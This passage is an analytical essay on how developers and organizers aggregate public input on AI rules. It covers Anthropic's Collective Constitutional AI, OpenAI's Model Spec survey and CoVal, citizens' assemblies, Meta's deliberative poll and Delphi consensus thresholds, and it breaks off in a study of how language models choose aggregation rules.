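Only 275 of the 1,127 statements were kept, a rejection rate of 76%, far above the medians of 14% and 30% in Gelauff's two types of conversation. Duplicates are one innocent explanation, since the criteria excluded them and a thousand people writing rules for a chatbot will often write the same rule. But Huang and colleagues don't break the rejections down by reason, so readers can't tell how many statements were duplicates and how many were rejected on a judgement call.

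Most of the criteria are uncontroversial, such as those against hateful or unintelligible statements. The relevance criterion limited more of what the public could ask for. CIP used it to remove "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. It also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI, as Huang and colleagues recount in the blog post. The exercise could only change a constitution, so it made some sense to leave out what a constitution can't do. But as a result, CIP dropped demands on the company, such as whom it serves and what it connects the model to, and kept demands on how the chatbot talks.

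Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. For example, a model that can send email could report a crime. CIP could have let people vote on statements judged infeasible and published the popular ones separately, as requests that the experiment couldn't meet. Participants would have used some of their votes on statements that couldn't affect the model, but Anthropic would have learned how many people wanted these things.

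### Seeds from Anthropic's own rules

The team wrote 21 seed statements before voting began, because participants in pilots without seeds had been confused about what to propose. Seven of the seeds drew on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them and the pool grew to 275 statements.

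Comparing the seeds with the final constitution partly supports this. At least nine of the 21 seeds are in it, some merged with participants' statements, but the constitution has 75 principles. Five of the nine come from the seven Anthropic-inspired seeds. The seeds that the team had tagged as potentially controversial were generally left out. Among the rest, all five Anthropic-inspired seeds were included, compared with four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion, and Anthropic's rules against cruelty and discrimination may be easier to agree with.

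Seeds also had an advantage in wording. A participant's statement that repeated a seed in different words could be rejected as a duplicate. If both versions remained at the final merging, the team could still keep the seed's wording, as it did when it merged one participant's statement, "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can", with a seed about being as helpful to the user as possible.

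The larger problem is how the team presented the seeds afterwards. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives two examples of public principles that resemble the company's own. One of them, about respecting human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, is a seed the team had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Participants did endorse it, so the agreement is real, but most readers would think the public had come up with the principle independently.

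The same thing happened with disagreement. Huang and colleagues illustrate "conflicting public statements" with two seeds that the team wrote itself, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Marking the seeds in every published list would have prevented this misunderstanding and the earlier one.

### Ninety-five ideas

To decide how many statements to keep, the team counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and found 95. It then ranked the public's statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), the product of the agreement rates in Polis's two opinion groups, and went down the list until it had 95 ideas. The last statement included had a GAC of 0.723.

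Huang and colleagues give two reasons. They hadn't adapted the training algorithms, so a constitution of familiar length and density was more likely to work. They also wanted to compare the two models, and saw no "true" threshold to use instead.

They say they chose the cut-off after running the public input process, and neither the main text nor the appendices mention an earlier rule. Others can repeat the calculation with the published code, but that doesn't establish when the team chose the cut-off.

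Still, this is a fairly good rule for an organizer to adopt late. The number 95 came from a document that existed before the votes, so the team would have found it hard to adjust the number to admit a favoured statement. Two people counted the ideas independently and then settled their differences. The team was mainly free to choose what to match. Huang and colleagues mention that they could have matched the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution (58), picked another threshold, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

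The choice mattered because the cut-off fell in the middle of the range. The median score was 0.70, so a cut-off there would have admitted about half of the 275 statements. A statement that scored 0.71 was left out, but would have been included if Anthropic's constitution had been slightly longer. It is hard to say whether this favoured Anthropic's existing rules, because that depends on what the statements just below the cut-off were about.

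In the blog post, Huang and colleagues describe a different rule, saying they kept all statements that passed "a threshold of consensus within both groups". Under the paper's rule, a statement with 99% agreement in one group and 74% in the other scores 0.733 and is included, while one with 84% agreement in both groups scores 0.706 and is excluded. A threshold of, say, 80% within each group would reverse both results. An analyst who repeated the work from the blog post alone could therefore produce a different constitution.

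CIP has since turned the method into a framework, described in its *Community Models*, that any group can use to write a constitution for an open model. The framework uses GAC, so a community that adopts the framework settles that part of the analysis before its members vote.

### Merging and rewording

Huang and colleagues decided to merge statements in response to the results. They explain that moderation left them with 275 statements, "far more than the 58 principles" in Anthropic's constitution, and that they didn't know how well training would work with such a long and repetitive list. They also thought it unfair for an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But they acknowledge that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and say they aren't sure they made the right choice.

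Merging similar statements affects training because an idea that appears in several principles has more influence on the model. Merging removed many repetitions from the public's constitution, while Anthropic's kept its own (the word "harmless" appears six times). The team turned ten statements about objectivity into four principles, and thirteen about honesty and reliability into eight. Objectivity was one of the themes that most distinguished the public's constitution from Anthropic's, so merging probably made the two models more alike.

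Three people merged the statements independently, then agreed on a common version. This guards against one person's mistakes, but less well against assumptions that all three share. They also published a table of what they had merged, which lets outsiders check the work. The table mistakenly lists two statements about asking users for clarification next to a principle about accepting people of all races, ages and religions, so readers can't tell which statements that principle came from.

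The team then rewrote everything as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", and tried to change as little as possible, but some meanings still changed. One participant wrote that AI should only be used as a tool for good, which is a demand on the people who use it. After merging and rewording, only a preference for responses oriented towards the good remained. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became a preference for the response "least intended to provide misinformation", which compares intentions instead of banning an outcome.

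Some of this rewording was unavoidable, because Constitutional AI works by comparing responses. But the team also considered a fixed template that would have asked for the response most consistent with a statement, quoting the statement unchanged. It rejected the template because the style differed from that of a constitution it knew worked. If the team had tested the template before the vote, there would have been no rewording left to do.

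### Describing the result

Huang and colleagues report that the two constitutions overlap by roughly 50% in concepts. They got this figure by labelling each principle with one or two words, looking for matches and discussing the borderline cases. In one such case, they matched a public principle against sexual harassment to an Anthropic principle against insulting, harassing or hateful responses. Anthropic printed the overlapping principles in bold, so readers can disagree with individual matches.

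It is less clear what the 50% is a share of. Suppose the two constitutions contain 95 ideas each and share 48. The shared ideas are 51% of either list, but only 34% of the 142 different ideas across both. A company that wanted to stress agreement would prefer the first figure, and a critic would prefer the second. The paper doesn't say when the measure of overlap was chosen.

They also report low polarization, using an index of their own:

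polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index is 0 when everyone takes the same side and 1 when the sides are equal. For the typical statement it was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points between agreement and disagreement. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could therefore "transcend partisan divides". But the index doesn't use party affiliation, and for privacy reasons they didn't break the votes down by demographic group. The index also depends on which statements are in the pool. Many were about being kind or truthful, and a pool with more statements about political censorship might have looked much more divided.

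A similar problem affects the claim about how harmless people found the finished models. Huang and colleagues report no significant difference in the blog post. In the paper, they report that the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on a rating based on people's choices between responses, and call the difference "only just statistically significant". In the abstract, they still describe the models as equivalent on this measure. The wording here favours the public's constitution, so the team's choices didn't all lean towards Anthropic's.

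The authors are open about most of this. They acknowledge their "researcher degrees of freedom" and call for sensitivity analyses, which would test how far the results change under other methodological choices. Others could use the published votes to test the grouping and the cut-off. Testing the merging and rewording would be harder, because the team did both by hand.

### How OpenAI asked

OpenAI had people rank four responses to each prompt and explain their rankings, rather than propose rules or comment on its Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and OpenAI let everyone write their explanations in their native language. Ranking examples is easier than judging a long policy document and reveals preferences that people might struggle to put into words, but somebody then has to work out which rules the rankings imply.

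*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the twelve principles from the February 2025 Spec that OpenAI wrote the prompts around. They include expressing uncertainty, presenting views from across the spectrum and not producing erotica or gore. OpenAI picked principles on which people could plausibly hold different values, which should have made agreement harder to find. But participants had little opportunity to object to the rest of the Spec.

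OpenAI must have fixed the prompts and responses before collecting any rankings, but its two accounts of how the responses were produced differ. According to OpenAI, a model wrote three responses to reflect different opinions, and GPT-4o, then one of its widely used models, wrote the fourth. Hitzig and colleagues write that four responses were chosen at random from a larger set that simulated different viewpoints. The mix of responses affects how easy they are to rank.

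### What 80% agreement could mean

OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to apply the Spec to the responses, and calls the model in this role its Model Spec Ranker. OpenAI writes that, on average, "people agreed with the Model Spec Ranker ~80% of the time", but gives no formula for this figure.

There are several ways to calculate how well two rankings agree. Suppose a participant ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the ranker puts them in the order B, A, C, D. Four responses make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, or 83%. If only the first choice counts, they don't agree at all. Two random rankings would agree on half of the pairs on average, but on the first choice only a quarter of the time. An 80% match on first choices would therefore be much more impressive than an 80% match on pairs.

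Pairs seem the more likely measure, since OpenAI used them in its later work. But a high share of matching pairs can come from easy comparisons. If one response is so bad that the participants and the ranker all put it last, they agree on three of the six pairs. Even if they agreed on the other three only by chance, agreement would average 75%.

The meaning of the 80% figure also depends on whether OpenAI compared the ranker with individuals or with the crowd's average. Hitzig and colleagues report both comparisons for a different score. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings first, the same score matched the order of about 75% of pairs. The second figure is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. OpenAI's phrase "people agreed" suggests, but doesn't confirm, that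 the 80% refers to individuals.

OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training involved data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's tastes instead of the Spec's content. OpenAI could test this by running the ranker without the Spec, or with a Spec that demands the opposite. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the Spec. OpenAI reports no such test, and it doesn't say whether it chose GPT-5 Thinking before seeing the agreement rates or tried other models.

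OpenAI didn't state a threshold for its headline claim that people "largely agree" with the Spec either. It found high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To calculate agreement for each part of the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance from 1 to 5, and used only those graded 5. Including the 4s might have changed these results, but OpenAI doesn't report having checked.

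### From disagreements to changes in the Spec

OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes. The ranker then applied the revised Spec, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought the resulting rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

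The automated method is faster and easier to trace, but it uses the same ranker to find the problem and to judge the solution, so a draft could succeed because it suited that model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this, and says the researcher also noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher had more room for interpretation, and so for bias. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, which would have been the most direct check on either method.

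OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It was less likely to adopt changes that were higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, especially at the platform level, where users can't override the rules. Public input therefore had the most influence on defaults that users can often change themselves. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had this policy before it saw the results.

According to the secondary account on LLMBase, one change that OpenAI adopted clarified what political discourse was permissible. OpenAI declined to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. Participants also wanted the model to allow erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that proposal until it had done more research and product work.

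The reasons are respectable. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees a single persuasive message can't easily judge the effect of millions. OpenAI similarly points out that participants judging erotica didn't have to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. The February 2025 Spec already contained principles against both targeted political manipulation and erotica, so the objections weren't new.

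But if OpenAI was unlikely to give way on these points, it could have said so before the survey in an adoption rule, an advance statement of what it would do with each kind of result. Participants would have known which answers could change the model. Readers could also more easily tell a long-standing limit from an objection the company thought of when it saw an unwelcome result.

Earlier public input may also have raised agreement with the Spec. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the document. A company that revises a text to suit one group should expect more agreement when it later surveys similar people. That is a good result for the Spec, but the 80% would then measure agreement with a partly revised document, not how well OpenAI's staff had guessed what the public wanted.

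### Criteria instead of rankings

The survey had a second part, which OpenAI analysed later under the name CoVal. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria for a good response and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria, but nobody else rated those. Language models then cleaned up the data, removing criteria they classified as unclear, contradictory, irrelevant or too subjective to apply, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

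Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and, for each prompt, selected up to four that had high ratings and didn't conflict with each other.

The full and core versions differ on a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, participants gave positive average ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to including relevant Islamic context. The core version doesn't mention religion. In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full version includes criteria for both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone, and the core version includes neither. A reader who saw only the core criteria would not know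 that people had disagreed.

The scoring rule for CoVal-full also involves a choice about how much numbers should count. If *n* people rated a criterion and their average rating was *r*, a response that meets it earns

*r* × *n*^(1/4)

before OpenAI scales the total. Suppose one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, while sixteen people give another an average of 4. The first is worth 10 points and the second 4 × 2 = 8, so one enthusiast outweighs sixteen mild supporters. With a square root instead of a fourth root, the second would be worth 16. Adding up all the ratings would make it worth 64. The fourth root protects strong minority views, but it also rewards anyone who writes their own criterion and gives it top marks.

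OpenAI tested the scores in a second study, in which 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of these people, 297 were newcomers, so the test didn't depend entirely on people who had helped to write the criteria. The full and core versions put about 90% of pairs in the same order, which suggests that the choice between them mattered little for this purpose. The criteria must have existed before this study, because OpenAI used them to write some of the responses. Hitzig and colleagues don't say whether the scoring rule also existed before the study.

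OpenAI then scored five of its own models and concluded that they "largely concord" with the crowd's preferences, because every score was well above 50%. For the core version, it explains, this means that models generally meet two of the four criteria. Someone less favourable to OpenAI could have written that its models miss up to half of what people asked for. A score of 50% would be a natural dividing line for a choice between two responses, but it isn't one here, because a model can easily meet or miss all four criteria.

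Hitzig and colleagues warn that there is no single correct way to combine preferences and recommend reporting contested prompts under alternative weightings. They also call for sensitivity analyses of the clean-up that language models performed. OpenAI released the full criteria partly so that others could try different methods.

### When the developers made each decision

In the table, "afterwards" means the developer says it made the decision after the votes or in response to them. "Not stated" means the developer doesn't say when it decided, so it may well have decided in advance.

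| Process | Decision | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Use Polis instead of All Our Ideas | In advance |
| | Write 21 seeds, seven based on Anthropic's constitution | In advance |
| | Set criteria for moderation | In advance |
| | Apply the criteria to each statement | Afterwards, as statements came in |
| | Define invalid participants | Not stated |
| | Use Polis's standard method of grouping | Not stated |
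| | Rank statements by GAC and stop at 95 ideas | Afterwards |
| | Merge similar statements | Afterwards |
| | Reword statements without a fixed template | Not stated |
| | Measure overlap and polarization | Not stated |
| OpenAI's survey | Select prompts and responses | In advance |
| | Use GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker | Not stated |
| | Choose the measure of agreement | Not stated |
| | Decide what counts as "largely agree" | Not stated |
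| | Draft changes to the Spec | Afterwards |
| | Adopt, defer or decline each change | Afterwards, partly on the basis of existing policy |
| CoVal | Choose the criteria that participants rate | In advance, except those they wrote themselves |
| | Set rules for the clean-up and the core version | Not stated |
| | Choose the scoring rule | Not stated |

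## Decision rules in citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Members of a citizens' assembly do much of what Polis leaves to an algorithm themselves. They sort ideas, agree on wording and decide what they can support, but the organizer usually sets the procedure. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury (a small assembly) in which about 20 Brussels residents considered a hypothetical AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. An outside organization recruited the jurors, prepared the programme and briefed the expert witnesses. It and the researchers together chose the jury's question, the scenario and the witnesses.

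The researchers wanted to know what citizens would require of such a system and where they would draw "redlines". A juror who preferred to leave these decisions to people would have had to challenge the premise of the exercise. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to plan the jury, conclude that its format narrowed the problem and discouraged other kinds of knowledge. No voting rule can correct that, so outsiders need to review the question put to jurors as well as the rules.

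### From draft to recommendation

In many assemblies, small groups draft recommendations with a facilitator's help and everyone then votes on them. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a different method, in which GPT-4 turned points of consensus into policy clauses, and experts and the public refined them before a final vote. With either method, the organizer can have people vote on the exact text that will appear in the report. In Anthropic's experiment, the team merged and reworded participants' statements after the vote, so participants could not vote on the final text.

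The threshold for adopting a recommendation varies widely. Ireland, where a parliamentary committee wants an assembly on AI, has a precedent in the Citizens' Assembly that voted on abortion in 2017. Parliament required that assembly to decide by a majority of members present and voting, with the chair breaking ties. The EU convened the European Citizens' Panels of 2021–22, including one that covered digital transformation, for its Conference on the Future of Europe. These panels adopted a recommendation only if it won at least 70% of the votes cast, a rule that would have made the Irish results very different.

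| Irish ballot | Support | Simple majority | 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't keep the constitutional article on abortion in full | 87% | Passes | Passes |
| Replace or amend the article instead of deleting it | 56% | Passes | Fails |
| Give parliament explicit power to legislate | 57% | Passes | Fails |
| Make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons | 64% | Passes | Fails |

With a 70% rule, the assembly would have rejected the existing article and recommended nothing in its place.

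A supermajority rule prevents a slim majority at one weekend's meeting from speaking for a whole country. It also favours the model's current behaviour, which continues if the assembly recommends nothing. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and 60% of members want a model to stop giving political opinions while 40% want it to continue. Neither proposal passes, so the model continues. An organizer who prefers a high threshold could reduce this advantage by requiring the developer to respond to every proposal that wins a simple majority, even if the assembly doesn't adopt it.

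Both rules also require a decision on how to count abstentions, which raise the same problem as passes on Polis. If only votes for and against count, a 40-person assembly with a 70% threshold can pass a recommendation with 12 votes for, 5 against and 23 abstentions. A minimum number of votes in favour, such as half the membership, would prevent this.

Members can vote on recommendations one by one or in bundles. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which produced 149 proposals in 2020, voted on groups of measures that served the same objective. Bundling saves time and keeps together measures that only work in combination. But a bundle can pass even if no measure in it has majority support. Suppose a bundle contains three measures, and three groups of members each like a different pair of them. Each group is 20% of the assembly, and the remaining 40% like none of the measures. Each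 measure has 40% support and would fail by itself. If people vote for a bundle when they like most of it, this one passes with 60%. Letting any member demand a separate vote on a measure would usually expose the problem.

Readers should also learn what the assembly rejected. The European panels listed the recommendations that missed the threshold in an annex, which shows how close each one came. A minority report also lets the losing side explain its reasons in its own words. However, if the organizer decides only after the vote which minorities can write one, it will be tempted to favor a minority that agrees with it. Setting the required number of signatures in advance avoids this. Whoever writes the final report has similar freedom over what goes into the summary, which members can limit by approving the text before they go home.

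### Should an AI report crimes?

Fair voting rules can still produce contradictory results. Suppose an assembly considers whether an assistant that can send email should report illegal activity, an idea that the moderators removed from Anthropic's experiment. Everyone agrees that the assistant should report a crime only if it can detect crimes reliably and the harm from false reports is tolerable. A third of the members think both conditions are met, a third think only the first is, and a third think only the second is. Each condition would then pass with two-thirds of the vote, but two-thirds of the members would vote against reporting.

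| Members | Detection is reliable | False reports are tolerable | The assistant should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Share voting yes | Two thirds | Two thirds | One third |

Although every member is consistent, the assembly's answer depends on what it votes on. If it votes on the premises, both pass, which implies that the assistant should report crimes, but two thirds of members vote against that conclusion when asked about it directly.

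This is the discursive dilemma, and it extends beyond majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent collective view on connected questions like these if it lets each member hold any consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike.

A higher threshold makes the contradiction rarer. If shares *a* and *b* of the members accept the two premises, the share who accept both is at least

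*a* + *b* − 1

If two thirds of members accept each premise, at least one third must accept the conclusion, so the example is the worst possible case. A 70% rule would block both premises here, but it would pass two premises with exactly 70% support each, and as few as 40% of members might then accept the conclusion. Each premise would need more than 75% support to guarantee a majority for the conclusion.

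An assembly that votes on premises gives reasons that others can check. For example, whether an assistant detects crimes reliably is partly a factual question that better tests might settle. A developer could also apply the assembly's reasons to cases its members never discussed. But the developer would be adopting a rule that two thirds of the members reject. Voting on premises also encourages tactical voting, since a member who objects only to false reports could help block the rule by also voting against the premise that detection is reliable.

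A vote on the conclusion follows what members want the assistant to do, but leaves the developer without a coherent explanation for it. I would let the vote on the conclusion decide whether the assistant reports crimes, because users will have to live with the result, and publish the votes on the premises next to it. Others may weigh this differently. An organizer shouldn't wait until after both votes to decide which one was advisory.

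### What a deliberative poll measures

A deliberative poll avoids some of these problems because it has no final vote. Participants fill in a questionnaire, read briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts and then privately fill in the questionnaire again. They don't draft or adopt anything together, so the conclusions depend more on the analyst's choices.

Meta sponsored a large poll of this kind, its Community Forum on generative AI, in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on 38 proposals about chatbots. A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating. People rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

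An analyst can report the final level of support or the change during the event. In Germany, support for letting informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships, rose from 25.7% to 37.2%. Opposition barely moved, from 50.2% to 50.5%, while the share answering "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 4.6%. These results could support a headline that support grew by almost half or one that half of participants were still opposed, and both would be accurate.

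The final level is the better answer to what an informed public wants. Chang and colleagues stress that opinions that didn't change are noteworthy too, since people held on to them after hearing the counterarguments. Change is more useful for judging what deliberation did, but only in comparison with the control group. If *P* is the participants' average rating and *C* the control group's, before (1) and after (2), the effect is

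(*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Subtracting the control group's change can make a significant result non-significant. Participants in all four countries became significantly more opposed to making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user. But ratings in the control groups also fell, and the difference between the two groups' changes was significant only in Brazil.

The control groups also have weaknesses. About 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of those invited to the control group completed the second questionnaire. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only answer questions. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 items before the event, although Chang and colleagues consider the differences small in substance.

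Whether "don't know" answers are counted can also determine whether a proposal has a majority. In Brazil, 49.7% agreed that chatbots should be able to give potentially offensive responses if users are informed, so Chang and colleagues count the proposal as lacking a majority. Excluding the 7.1% who didn't know would raise agreement to 53.5%.

### One forum, several headlines

Meta published four key findings from the forum. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, writes that a majority thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations if people are informed, and that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations". The majority claim is true in every country, but whether agreement rose depends on how it is measured.

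| Using past conversations if the user is informed | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour after deliberation | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| Change in share in favour (points) | −0.4 | −2.6 | +11.3 | +7.3 |
| Change in average rating | −0.12 | −0.25 | +0.49 | +0.09 |
| Change in average rating beyond the control group's | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

When all participants are pooled, the share in favour rises by about four points, which may be what Broxmeyer had in mind. But Chang and colleagues say the forum should be seen as four independent deliberations, and only Spain's increase is significant relative to the control group. In the United States, part of the rise came from people who had previously answered "don't know". Among Americans who gave an answer, support rose from 73.3% to 76.9%, which is about half the increase shown in the table.

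Broxmeyer also writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%". That number matches the rise in the share of Germans who could correctly say what it means when a chatbot hallucinates, which is a measure of knowledge rather than opinion. The largest change in a country's views on any proposal was about 16 points.

The other organizers emphasized different findings. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, a short summary from the university centre behind the poll, highlights more positive views of AI, a narrowing gap between users and non-users, and high ratings for the event. It gives no results for individual proposals. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that helped run the forum, analysed a sample of the discussions and singled out Spain and Brazil as strongly against romantic relationships with chatbots. In the questionnaires, opposition to allowing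 such relationships was highest in Germany. Both findings can be right, because opponents may speak with more conviction in one country and be more numerous in another.

Either side of that debate could cite Brazil's questionnaires. After deliberating, 78.2% of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, and 63.7% wanted users to be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way, so at least 41.9% must have favoured both. The tension lies within individual people's answers, unlike in the discursive dilemma. An analyst who reports only one of the two proposals hides that tension.

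### Were the plans registered?

Chang and colleagues mention no registered analysis plan for the Meta forum. They publish results for all the proposals, so outsiders can check the headline findings. But their comparison with the control groups covers 36 items in four countries, or 144 tests. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would still be significant at the usual 5% level. They found 30 significant results, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could well explain some. Naming a handful of main items beforehand would have made it clearer which results to trust.

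Stanford ran another deliberative poll in October 2025, on proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make or inform decisions about people in areas such as employment and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The lab's summary doesn't mention a registered plan either, though one may exist.

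The small Colorado group shows why a plan would help. Even in a random sample, a result of 50% has a margin of error of almost 14 points with 52 people, compared with about 7 points with 202. A 60% majority in the Colorado sample could therefore come from an evenly split population. An organizer should decide beforehand whether to report such a group's results separately, because with dozens of questions, a few surprising differences between Colorado and the country are almost certain to appear by chance.

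Readers get even less information about the forum on AI agents that Stanford held in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier uses with safeguards. The announcement contains no percentages, and the full briefing is available only on request.

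Registration is possible in this field. Investigators at Stanford and other universities registered a plan for an experiment on AI-assisted deliberation, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025). The registry published it on 28 February 2025, but the listed start date was 1 February, so a reader would need to know when the first results came in to tell whether the plan preceded them.

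### What medicine learned about "consensus"

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in Delphi panels, where experts rate statements privately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's ratings between rounds. The results are often used in clinical guidelines, so how the panel defines consensus matters.

Diamond and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies. Of the 98 that set out to assess consensus, 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. In 86 studies, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had specified a threshold beforehand. In the other 44, the researchers may have decided what to call consensus after seeing the ratings.

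Grant and colleagues (*Lack of preregistered analysis plans...*, 2018) applied several common definitions of consensus to the same ratings from eight online panels. The share of items that reached consensus ranged from 0% to 84%, depending on the definition. Not every definition would suit every panel, so a careful researcher has less choice than this range suggests. Still, a researcher who wanted to report broad agreement, or none, could have found a published precedent for doing so.

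ACCORD, a 35-item reporting guideline for consensus methods in medicine, appeared in 2024. Researchers who follow it state how they defined consensus and why, and whether they registered the study in advance. A panel that registered nothing can comply by saying so, which makes late decisions easier to spot but doesn't prevent them. Unlike members of expert panels, members of citizens' assemblies meet and argue, but the assemblies' organizers could adopt the same disclosure rules with almost no extra work.

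### What to settle before the first session

Fixing every rule in advance takes some control away from the members, who may reasonably want a say in how they decide. The organizer can publish default rules and let members change them by vote at the first session, before anyone has drafted a recommendation. After that, the rules should stay as they are. A full registration document needs more detail, but an assembly should at least settle the following:

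1. The exact question, who may change it, and whether members may answer that the system shouldn't be built.
2. Who drafts recommendations, who may edit them, and the point after which any change of wording requires a new vote.
3. How much support a draft needs to reach the final ballot, and who can demand that a bundle be split.
4. The answers on the ballot, the order of the votes and whether voting is secret.
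5. The threshold, what it is a percentage of, the minimum number of votes in favour, and what happens in a tie.
6. Whether premises or conclusions decide the outcome when the two conflict.
7. How many rounds of voting there will be, and when members may vote again on a proposal that failed.
8. How many members can demand a minority report, how long it may be and where it will appear.
9. Who writes the final report, how they choose the findings for the summary, and whether members must approve it.
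10. For a deliberative poll, which few items are the main ones, whether the headline will give final levels or changes relative to the control group, and which countries or subgroups will get separate results.

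## When a language model filters, codes or combines the answers

An organizer can leave many aggregation choices to a language model. OpenAI had models clean up its participants' criteria, and Konya and colleagues had GPT-4 draft policy clauses. Mushkani notes in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) that public institutions already use models to summarize records, sort service requests and prepare engagement materials. A model can read ten thousand comments in less time than an organizer needs to recruit human readers. But the model also makes any choice the instructions leave open, often without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

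### What passes to the model

Instructing a language model to remove irrelevant statements during moderation leaves the model to determine what the consultation is about. For example, if a participant writes "The AI should remember what I told it last month", a model without long-term memory might reject the statement as infeasible, and the organizer would lose a request for change.

When a model merges duplicates, it decides which statements mean the same thing and which wording to keep. "Never give medical advice" and "Be careful with medical advice" are about the same topic. If the model already gives careful medical advice and merges the two under the second wording, the merged statement describes what the model already does, and the demand for change is lost.

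Coding means assigning free-text answers to themes. "It lectures me when I ask about alcohol" could go under tone or refusals. A developer can address a complaint about tone by softening a few phrases, but may have to change what the model will discuss to address one about refusals.

A model that writes the summary chooses which themes come first and when to write "some" or "many". If several accurate figures are available, it can favour current policy by quoting the one that makes objections look rarest.

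To score how well answers agree with an existing rulebook, as OpenAI did with its Spec, the model must interpret both. A rule such as "be balanced" is vague enough to fit many preferences, so a generous reading will produce a lot of agreement.

A model that writes the analysis code must also choose how to handle passes, duplicates and unfinished questionnaires. The rule for passes can determine whether a statement counts as agreed, but it is one line of code that the organizer may never read.

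These choices can favour a model's present behaviour even if the model has no wish to protect itself. Developers train models to behave in particular ways, and a model may treat the trained behaviour as the normal case.

### Choosing a rule without asking

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what models do when the right way to combine preferences is itself in question. Two people rate five options, and the model has to recommend one for both. In one of the test cases, the ratings were:

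| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

One standard rule picks C, the option with the highest sum of ratings. Another, called least misery, compares the lower rating each option received and picks D, where that rating is highest. The first rule resembles scoring a Polis statement by its overall support, and the second resembles scoring it by its support in the group that supports it least.

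Du used 2,000 sets of ratings, half of them random and half from MovieLens, a public database of film ratings. Each set went to three models with three versions of the request, which produced 18,000 responses. The first version didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the second kept that decision for the users, and the third left it to the model. The two rules picked different winners in 1,200 of the sets, and the table covers only those.

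| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
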